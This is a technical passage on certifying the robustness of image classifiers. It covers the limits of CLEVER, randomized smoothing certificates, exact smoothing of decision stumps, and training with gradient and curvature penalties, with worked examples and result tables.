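The last complaint was that CLEVER fails silently, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method doesn't apply to it. A simple check would catch the extreme case in which every sampled gradient is exactly zero, but not a model in which rounding hides only the most sensitive part.

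### How narrow the ramps must be

The ramp argument is correct as mathematics, but it requires extremely narrow ramps. Suppose the ramps fill a fraction ρ of the range. The function has to climb just as far in less space, so its slope is 1/ρ on a ramp and zero elsewhere. If n coordinates pass through such ramps and CLEVER draws N samples, the chance of missing every ramp is about

(1 − ρ)^(nN).

This assumes that the sampled coordinates are independent and spread evenly across the steps, which is roughly true when the neighbourhood covers many steps. Setting the chance to one half gives ρ ≈ 0.69/(nN). With 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 samples, the results are:

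| What passes through the ramps | Largest ρ with an even chance of missing them all | Slope on a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| One number inside the network | 3.4 in a million | 295,000 |
| 3,072 inputs (CIFAR-10 image) | 1.1 in a billion | 910 million |
| 150,528 inputs (typical ImageNet image) | 2.2 in 100 billion | 44 billion |

Even when the input is a single number, sampling would miss ramps that fill five millionths of the range only about 36% of the time. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration fill a fifth of the range, so in every sample about 600 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs would be on ramps, each with a derivative five times its usual size. The Euclidean norm of the gradient would typically rise by a factor of about √5, and the score would fall by more than half instead of rising.

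A sample that lands on a very narrow ramp has an even larger effect. The fitted endpoint can't be below the largest observed norm, so one hit pushes the score close to zero. Suppose the margin is 2 and the original classifier's steepest gradient is 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. With ramps in a single internal number that carries all the sensitivity, the score is 5 if every sample misses the ramps and about 0.000002 if one hits. The smaller score is a valid safe radius, since the ramps are that steep, but it is too small to be useful.

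Ramps this narrow can also be too fine for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent. With 255 steps, a ramp that fills 3.4 millionths of each step is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ wide. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers above 0.125 are at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the whole ramp can fit between two of them, and the computed output jumps from one step to the next. The ramps needed for 3,072 inputs are thousands of times narrower. So although the ramp version proves that Lipschitz continuity alone does not make sampling reliable, the practical danger comes from ordinary rounding and saturation, which hide the gradient without such precise design.

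### The reply from CLEVER's authors

Weng and colleagues replied in a second paper later in 2018, arguing that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their own network works. These users can see the rounding step and use BPDA to collect straight-through gradients at the sampled points instead of the true gradients, which are zero.

They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network for ImageNet photographs, with 100 images and the 204,800 samples used above. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero. The other was JPEG compression at a quality of 75%. These are the average Euclidean scores:

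| Rival class | No transformation | Reduced bit depth | JPEG compression | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by about a fifth to a quarter rather than raising them to the cap of 5. This resolves the staircase example, provided the evaluator knows the staircase is there. Weng and colleagues concluded that neither transformation makes the network more robust.

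However, the substitute restores only the gradient of the network behind the rounding step and does not account for the jumps in the rounding itself. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, reducing the depth to 3 bits creates steps of about 0.125. A change of 0.004 in one pixel can therefore move the network's input by 0.125, which is more than the average runner-up score of 0.102. Even with a perfect estimate of the network's steepest gradient, the score would not be a safe radius for the combined system. The rounding bound in the previous section accounts for these jumps by adding the step size to the allowed change.

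Weng and colleagues also replied that they compute gradients from raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final softmax. This is an advantage over methods that use probabilities, but it does not help with the problem Goodfellow had described, in which sigmoids inside the network saturate.

Another part of the reply misses the objection by treating it as a concern about outsiders who estimate gradients from small differences in output. The reply notes that CLEVER uses backpropagation instead, but backpropagation also gives a gradient of zero for a staircase function, which is why the reply needed a substitute gradient.

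After this exchange, CLEVER is still usable on a network if all the masking steps are known and have good substitutes. It is easy to find a good substitute for rounding, but harder for a threshold deep inside a network. Even with good substitutes, the score remains an estimate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sided with Goodfellow on this point and described CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

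### Sampling the curvature

The same paper introduced second-order CLEVER, for networks with second derivatives. It puts a sampled estimate of the curvature constant β into the earlier formula for a safe radius, together with the margin and the gradient norm b at x. Only β needs sampling, because b requires a single gradient. At each sampled point, Weng and colleagues estimate the size of the Hessian with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. They keep each batch's maximum and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, as before. These experiments used only Euclidean distance, so they are not affected by the theorem's use of the wrong norm for b, noted earlier.

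They compared both versions on the seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10 described earlier, using 20,000 samples per estimate. With the least likely class as the target, the average score was 0.057 for the first-order version and 0.051 for the second-order version, while an attack needed an average change of 0.310. With a random target class, the scores were 0.049 and 0.036, and the attack needed 0.264.

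Both scores were therefore five to seven times smaller than the attack distances. The true distance to a label change could be anywhere below the attack distance, so this gap could come from loose bounds, a weak attack or both. The two scores also differed substantially on individual images. Against the least likely class, the larger score exceeded the smaller by more than 40% on average. Weng and colleagues nevertheless took the closeness of the two averages as a sign that the scores agree.

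Taking the larger of two radii is safe when both are proven but risky when both are estimates, because it favours whichever estimate has the larger upward error. The second-order version also fails on Goodfellow's counterexample, since a staircase has zero curvature wherever it has zero slope. Both b and the estimate of β would be zero, and the radius would again rise to its cap.

### Uses since 2025

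CLEVER is still a standard reference. Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey includes extreme value theory among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. Han and Kim list CLEVER among works that seek tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, although CLEVER doesn't produce an upper bound.

Some recent papers use the name CLEVER for a different quantity. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CLEVER with its own measure on four CIFAR-10 networks. Its version of CLEVER is the size of the gradient, rather than the margin divided by that size, so a lower value is supposed to mean a more robust model. This version ranked the networks in the same order as a separate Lipschitz estimate, which is unsurprising because both measure gradients.

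In the gradient-based version, a vision transformer appeared more robust than ResNet-18, with a value of 1.35 compared with 1.99. But Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 39% of images for the transformer and 23% for ResNet-18, and a projected gradient attack also succeeded more often on the transformer. Leaving out the margin may explain some of this disagreement, because the size of a gradient by itself depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores.

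In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) replace the sampling with one gradient and one curvature measurement at the input. They say the result is not a certified radius.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, depart furthest from the original. They list CLEVER among their certified robustness metrics, but compute it as the average distance between 100 examples of the same class. This formula doesn't use a gradient, a margin or a classifier, so it would give any two models the same score on the same examples. Yet in their tests, changing inputs by 0.01 left a neural network with 95.5% accuracy and cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%.

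## Making any classifier smooth by averaging over noise

CLEVER uses random points to estimate a maximum, which may lie in a region too small for any sample to hit. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the classifier with its average output over random noise added to the input, and estimates that average by sampling. The averaged function is smooth even if the original has many jumps, and limits on its slope and curvature follow from the noise alone.

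Let f(x) be 1 if a classifier gives x a particular label and 0 otherwise. The average is

p(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In other words, p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of x that label. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever label has the highest probability.

### Where the smoothness comes from

Moving x slides the bell curve of the noise across a fixed f. To differentiate p, we therefore differentiate the bell curve and never need a derivative of f. The result, as stated by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, is ∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ². Limits on slope and curvature follow in four steps:

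1. Pick any direction and let z be the noise in that direction divided by σ, so that z has a standard normal distribution. The slope of p in that direction is E[z f]/σ.
2. Since f lies between 0 and 1, E[z f] is largest when f is 1 wherever z is positive and 0 elsewhere. It then equals 1/√(2π), about 0.399.
3. Differentiating a second time gives the curvature in that direction, E[(z² − 1) f]/σ².
4. This is largest when f is 1 wherever z is beyond ±1 and 0 in between. The expectation is then 2φ(1), about 0.484, where φ is the standard normal density. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives the lower limit, −0.484.

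The averaged function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.399/σ and a curvature constant of at most 0.484/σ² in Euclidean distance. Both limits hold for any classifier, with any number of layers or inputs. Neither limit can be lowered, because some classifiers reach them. A classifier with one flat boundary through x reaches the first, and one with two parallel boundaries, each σ away from x on opposite sides, reaches the second.

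Earlier proofs gave looser limits on curvature. Singla and Feizi proved a limit of 1/σ², and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gives 2/σ² for outputs between 0 and 1.

### Averaging a hard threshold

A function that is 0 below x = 0.1 and 1 from there on has zero gradient at x = 0. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 gives p(x) = Φ((x − 0.1)/0.25), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At x = 0, p is Φ(−0.4) = 0.345 and its slope is 1.47, so the gradient now reflects the nearby jump.

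The smoothed label changes when p reaches 0.5, a rise of 0.155. We can bound the distance to that point in three ways:

| Method | Quantities used | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest possible slope | 0.399/σ = 1.60 | 0.097 |
| Slope at x = 0 and curvature limit | 1.47 and 0.484/σ² = 7.7 | 0.086 |
| Standard smoothing certificate | σ = 0.25 and Φ⁻¹(0.655) = 0.4 | 0.100 |

The last radius is exact. It comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who proved that if the most likely label has probability p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the smoothed label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

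R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, label 0 has probability 0.655 at x = 0, so R = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

### Why the inverse normal gives a larger radius

The slope can reach the limit of 0.399/σ only where p is ½. Repeating Step 2 with the average fixed at p gives a smaller upper limit for other values of p. The f that makes the average steepest is then 1 on the top fraction p of the values of z and 0 on the rest, so the slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

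The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) stretches the scale to compensate. By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and this ratio is at most 1/σ everywhere. The function equals zero at the boundary, where p = ½, so the distance to the boundary is at least σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues credit the 1/σ limit to two later papers, including *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

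| Probability of the top label | Radius from the slope limit | Radius from the inverse normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 1.25σ | 3.09σ |

The plain slope bound cannot exceed 1.25σ, because p can be at most ½ above its value at the boundary, while the other radius has no upper limit.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any given p_A, the worst case is a classifier with a single flat boundary, and the formula gives the true distance to that boundary. The hard threshold is such a classifier, which is why its result was exact.

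### What the gradient of the average adds

A small gradient rules out the flat boundary, so knowing the gradient can increase the radius. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and σ = 0.25. At x = 0 the average is 0.954, so the radius is 0.42. But the average has zero slope at that point, so the noisy copies labeled 0 can't all be on one side. In the worst case they are split evenly between two sides, and the radius rises to 0.50, which is the true distance.

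Levine and colleagues derived this certificate and proved that it is the best possible one for a given average and gradient. They consider this a negative result, because the radius grows little when the average is high. Even with a gradient of zero, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at an average of p = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at p = 0.99.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently found the same Euclidean radius and worked out the shape of the whole safe region. The region is a ball when computed from the average alone, but adding the gradient makes it extend farther in some directions than in others. Its shortest extent is directly against the gradient, and this determines the Euclidean radius, so the radius increases only marginally. The gains are larger for ℓ₁ distance and for changes to a single colour channel,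 because those constraints usually exclude the worst direction.

Averaging the hard threshold over noise gives a slope of 1.47, the steepest possible when the average is 0.345. Only a base classifier with a single flat boundary can reach that slope. The radius stays at 0.1, but if the input had more coordinates, the safe region would grow from a ball to the half-space below the threshold.

The Hessian and higher derivatives would add more information. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the derivatives of p at one point determine p everywhere, so knowing all of them would give the exact region in which the top label's probability stays above ½. They give a general framework for using higher derivatives, but their practical certificates use no derivatives beyond the gradient.

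Even the smoothed classifier's gradient is hard to measure. Averaging the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input doesn't work, because for a hard threshold every sampled gradient is zero, although the smoothed classifier has a slope of 1.47. Instead, one has to multiply each noise vector by the classifier's output and average the products, but the result is very noisy. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the whole gradient vector takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and almost a trillion for an ImageNet image.

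The Euclidean certificate requires only the gradient's length, which takes fewer samples to estimate. Even on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, though, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains until they used 10 million samples per image. They therefore proposed a test that needs fewer samples, which evaluates the classifier at both x + ε and x − ε. These two copies lie on opposite sides of x, so if both get the wrong label, no single step can move towards both. The number of samples this test needs doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, and it gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

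### Using the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant

The standard formula for the radius assumes a worst case in which the base classifier's output jumps from 1 to 0. If the base classifier outputs probabilities with Lipschitz constant L, the fall from 1 to 0 takes a distance of at least 1/L, so the worst case becomes a ramp of that width. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive a larger radius.

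With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the steepest possible slope of the average at p = ½ falls from 3.32 to 2.81, so the radius grows by about 18% when p is close to ½. The gain shrinks as p approaches 1. It also shrinks as σ increases, because noise much wider than the ramp blurs a ramp and a jump almost equally.

The constant L is hard to find. Delattre and colleagues estimated it for several networks by a gradient search within 0.15 of each image, and they describe the radii they report as approximations. Such a search can miss the steepest point. The proof also needs a constant that holds wherever the noise lands, which is usually much farther than 0.15 from the image. With σ = 0.12, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 6.7.

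For an ordinary 110-layer network trained with noise, the search gave an estimate of 19 for the Lipschitz constant, while multiplying the layers' constants gave a proven bound of almost 10 billion. For a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the estimate was 4.8 and the proven bound was 6. With the proven bound of L = 6, the larger radius would be a real certificate, but the gain near p = ½ would be only about 8%.

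### What the certificate costs

The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original, so anyone who relies on it needs to deploy the averaged one. Suppose the original outputs 1 everywhere except between x = 0.010 and x = 0.011, where it outputs 0. With σ = 0.25, the average at x = 0 is 0.9984 and the certified radius is 0.74, although the original changes its label 0.01 away.

Averaging can also change correct labels. The classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.38 at x = 0 when σ = 1, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 even at the centre of that region. Networks also perform badly on noisy images unless they have been trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training set.

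For a neural network, p has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower limit on p from the count, using a standard method for proportions that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above ½, put it into σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

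Unlike CLEVER's sampling, averaging 0s and 1s gives a valid confidence limit for any classifier. A region too small for the samples to hit can't change the average much. For each input, there is still a chance of up to 0.1% that the certified radius is too large.

The number of samples limits the radius. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 2.29σ, close to the 2.33σ that would hold if p were known to be 0.99, but 100 samples certify only 1.35σ. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies that all agree. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card in 2019. Brau and colleagues contrast this with networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant, which give a deterministic certificate after a single evaluation.

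With many classes, the formula that uses p_B can certify inputs whose top label has a probability below ½, but it needs limits that hold for all classes at once. On ImageNet this means dividing the permitted error among 1,000 classes, which loosens every limit. Delattre and colleagues merge unlikely classes into groups, typically leaving three to five, and get tighter limits from the same number of evaluations.

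The guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ changes. For an input with n values, a Euclidean radius of R guarantees only that each value can change by up to R/√n. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.33/255 for a typical ImageNet image, which is less than one step of 8-bit colour.

Other kinds of noise don't solve this. Mohapatra and colleagues cite several proofs that a smoothed classifier can't combine high accuracy with a large certified ℓ∞ radius in high dimension. Those proofs cover only certificates based on the average, so certificates that use higher derivatives could in principle do better. In practice, the ℓ∞ certificate requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and estimating that sum takes a number of samples proportional to n. They therefore still get the ℓ∞ radius by dividing the Euclidean radius by √n.

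Higher resolution may offset part of the loss. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognizable under more noise per pixel, which allows a larger σ.

### Exact averages for decision stumps

Some classifiers are simple enough to average over noise exactly, without sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for ensembles of decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split.

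The method first combines all the stumps that use the same input. The noise is independent across inputs, so the combined outputs are independent too, and Φ gives the probability of each possible output. The method then adds these outputs one input at a time, tracking the probability of every possible total.

For example, suppose three stumps use different inputs and vote 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under the noise. After the first two stumps, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 votes are 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. Adding the third gives a probability of 0.398 for two votes and 0.504 for three, so the majority is 1 with probability 0.902. The certified radius is 1.29σ, with no sampling error. Horváth and colleagues round each stump's output to one of about 100 levels before smoothing, which keeps the number of possible totals manageable in large ensembles. The certificate is therefore exact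 for the rounded ensemble.

In telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the method certified 89.6% of the images against Euclidean changes of up to 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for stumps, which bounds the worst change directly. The two methods certify different classifiers, since only the new one averages over noise. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds. On 1s and 5s, the average certified radius was 33% larger with exact averaging than with 100,000 samples per image, mainly because exact averaging removes the cap that sampling puts on the radius.

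The stumps also have to work well under noise. On a breast cancer dataset with noise of σ = 1, smoothed stumps classified 26% of cases correctly when trained on clean data and 100% when trained for the noise.

Exact averaging doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because such trees can share several inputs and their outputs are then no longer independent. The search over tree cells described earlier can handle these ensembles, but its exact version becomes impractical with many inputs.

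Another way to avoid sampling is to choose noise with few possible values and evaluate the classifier with each one added to the input. Horváth and colleagues cite schemes of this kind that give deterministic certificates for ℓ₁ changes and for changes confined to a patch of the image. Quantized inputs suit this approach because each takes only finitely many values. But the noise must be coordinated across pixels, since independent noise with 256 levels on each of n pixels would have 256ⁿ combinations.

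### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing needs only the labels of noisy copies, so it works with networks far too large for the layer-by-layer bounds in earlier sections. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer ImageNet network in 2019, when no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
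| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The best recent Euclidean results come from putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Such models caused trouble earlier because their gradients are hard to compute, but smoothing uses no gradients. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined, so the classifier can be a strong network that was never trained on noisy images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses a network with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and tests it with σ between 1 and 2.

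*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model used for denoising estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand this shift gave the highest certified accuracy then reported on ImageNet for Euclidean perturbations.

Most of this work uses the same σ for every image, although some images tolerate more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) considers alternatives to a single global noise level. Varying σ between inputs requires care because the proof compares averages at x and x + δ under the same σ.

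*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to avoid most of the sampling by replacing the network with its linear approximation near the input and calculating the effect of the noise with a formula. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification almost ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ₁ radius of 3 with uniform noise, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the earlier method.

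Those figures depend on how well the linear approximation holds across the whole range of the noise. For the hard threshold at 0.1, the linear approximation at x = 0 is the constant 0, so its average over the noise is also 0. The true average is 0.345. The formula would therefore give an infinite radius, when the true radius is 0.1. Unless the method also bounds the approximation error, its radii are estimates rather than certificates.

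## Training networks whose local gradients are informative

Randomized smoothing leaves the original network unchanged and averages its outputs. One can instead train the network so that its gradient accurately predicts how its output changes near an input. This gives no certificate, but it can make the network harder to attack successfully, and it makes a failed gradient attack better evidence of robustness. Both the gradient and the remainder should be small compared with the margin.

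### Small gradients at the training images

The simplest method penalizes the gradient during training. Finlay and Oberman minimize the average over the training set of

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖*²,

where ℓ is the loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the star marks the dual norm.

This penalty acts only at the training images, so a network can satisfy it by being flat at each image and steep a short distance away. Suppose the loss near an image at x = 0 has the shape of the earlier steep sigmoid, σ(k(x − 0.1)). Raising k from 10 to 100 lowers the penalty because the slope at x = 0 almost vanishes, but the network is no safer because the loss still passes ½ at x = 0.1.

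Trained networks also have misleadingly small gradients. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the loss gradient of an ordinary 50-layer network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Its ℓ₁ norm averaged about 3,000 overall, but only 0.03 on the 0.25% of photographs where a ten-step projected gradient attack failed. AutoAttack fooled the network on every photograph, including those with tiny gradients.

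### When the penalty limits the worst case

Finlay and Oberman derived a condition under which the penalty does limit the worst-case loss. They consider an attacker who may choose a change v of any size and maximizes the loss minus ‖v‖²/(2δ), so a larger δ means that less is subtracted for a given change. Let C be an upper limit on the curvature of the loss over all inputs, and let b be the dual norm of ∇ℓ(x).

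1. By the earlier curvature bound, a change of length s raises the loss by at most bs + Cs²/2.
2. After paying, the attacker gains at most bs − (1/δ − C)s²/2.
3. If δC is below 1, this is a downward parabola in s, with its peak at s = δb/(1 − δC).
4. The height of the peak is δb²/(2(1 − δC)).

The worst-case loss after payment is therefore at most

ℓ(x) + δ/(2(1 − δC)) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*²,

which is the penalized loss with λ = δ/(1 − δC). If δC is 1 or more, the curvature term can grow as fast as the payment, and the argument gives no limit. The published derivation takes the remainder to be Cε², but the published constant requires Cε²/2. The larger remainder would put 1 − 2δC in the denominator.

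This result agrees with the earlier bound for a neighbourhood of radius ε. The penalty for a change of length up to ε is at most ε²/(2δ), so adding ε²/(2δ) to the bound on the penalized loss gives a bound on the loss itself. Choosing the δ that minimizes this bound gives ℓ(x) + bε + Cε²/2.

Practitioners choose λ without knowing δ or C. Any λ corresponds to δ = λ/(1 + λC), which always meets the condition but shrinks as C grows. With λ = 1, the loss within distance 0.1 can exceed the penalized loss by at most 0.01 if C = 1, but by as much as 0.5 if C = 99. The penalty does not prevent C from growing during training, and for a ReLU network no finite C exists.

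Finlay and Oberman nevertheless trained ReLU networks this way, with some success. They took a step of length h = 0.01 along the gradient and penalized the squared change in loss divided by h², which takes less computation than differentiating the gradient. They argue that this also discourages a large remainder, because a steep rise in loss within the step increases the penalty. However, the step is much shorter than the average Euclidean change of 0.81 that attacks on their most robust CIFAR-10 network needed.

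They tested ℓ∞ changes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the best result from several attacks, one of which used no gradients:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 h |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 h |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 h |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 h |

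The penalty gave a large improvement in less than half the time adversarial training took. But adversarial training at 2/255 was more accurate in all three columns.

The same experiment shows the risk of estimating the remainder by sampling. For the network with the gradient penalty, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but the attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%.

### The same penalty with smooth activations

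Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether kinks interfere with a gradient penalty. For changes of at most ε per pixel, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so they penalized the ℓ₁ norm without squaring it. They started from a trained 50-layer ReLU network for ImageNet and made two copies with smooth activations. One used GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other used SiLU, which is zσ(z). After brief retraining to recover from the swap, all three versions had the same 50 epochs (passes through the training set) of training. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

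| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial, three steps | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial, three steps | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial, three steps | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised accuracy under attack by 23 percentage points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty failed to learn the task, as its clean accuracy shows, rather than becoming flat at the images and steep nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this failure to the optimizer, which has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or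 off, and its derivative gives no information about the jump.

Kinks may not be the whole explanation, since Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks with a different version of the penalty. Even smooth networks failed to train when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes. The ReLU comparison used one network design and one training recipe, and it does not appear to have been independently replicated.

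With a larger and more modern network, the penalty came close to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activations, on unaltered ImageNet photographs only:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.8 s |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.9 s |

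The gap widens with distance, as expected when a method controls only the gradient at the image. Under a separate 100-step attack, the gap was less than ten points at every radius up to 32/255, and both networks' accuracy approached zero as the radius grew, as it should under an effective attack.

The direction of the gradient also matters. In another experiment on the same transformer, they trained the gradient of a class score to line up with the edges in the photograph, without penalizing the gradient's size. This network had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% after ordinary training.

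### How sharply an activation should bend

The largest second derivative of a smooth activation measures how sharply it bends. It is 0.25 for softplus and a/2 for zσ(az), which approaches ReLU as a grows. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this quantity in three families of activations, including zσ(az) and an adjustable softplus. After adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two network designs, two image datasets and three versions of adversarial training.

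On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network using zσ(az) with a largest second derivative of 7 kept 54.8% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so the ends of the range are uncertain. The largest second derivative also doesn't determine robustness by itself. It is 0.8 for GELU and 1.0 for ELU, but the ELU network kept only 43.1% accuracy.

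Their theory concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. They derived a formula in which the activation's second derivative contributes to the Hessian with respect to the weights. They found that the diagonal entries of this Hessian were smallest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Small entries indicate a flatter loss, which earlier work had associated with better performance on new data. But they measured the Hessian in networks with ordinary training, while the robustness results come from adversarially trained ones. Flatness in the weights also does not by itself limit the effect of changing an input, as Opazo's counterexample showed.

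An activation that performs well under attack can be a bad choice for a curvature certificate, because a gentler activation would give a lower bound on curvature with respect to the input. In a two-layer network with fixed weights, the proven curvature bound is proportional to the bound on σ″. The largest second derivative of softplus is 1/4, so sharpening it until that maximum is 7 would make the curvature bound 28 times higher.

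An earlier study seems to contradict the 2026 result. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, did relate activations to curvature in the inputs. They found that the input Hessian had larger eigenvalues when the activation bent more sharply, and they recommended low curvature. They too tested zσ(az), using 18-layer networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

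| a | Largest second derivative | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Low curvature kept training and test accuracy close together, which is what the title means by less overfitting. But test accuracy was highest at a second derivative of 5, within the range that Yu and colleagues later found. The two studies' measurements agree, but their recommendations differ because the first focused on the gap between training and test accuracy and the second on test accuracy itself.

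An activation function can reduce the gap without being smooth. Singla and colleagues also tested leaky ReLU, which has a slope of k instead of 0 for negative inputs and so still has a kink. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 cut the gap from 33 points to 4, while accuracy on attacked test images fell by less than one point.

### Penalizing changes in the gradient

Training can also penalize how much the gradient changes near each image. The idea came from networks trained on adversarial examples, whose loss is much less curved than that of ordinary networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared attacks of size 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 network before and after adversarial training. Before adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack but 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, it was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack, so one gradient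 step had become almost as effective as twenty.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they penalized curvature directly, in a method called CURE (curvature regularization). The starting point is

E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²/h²,

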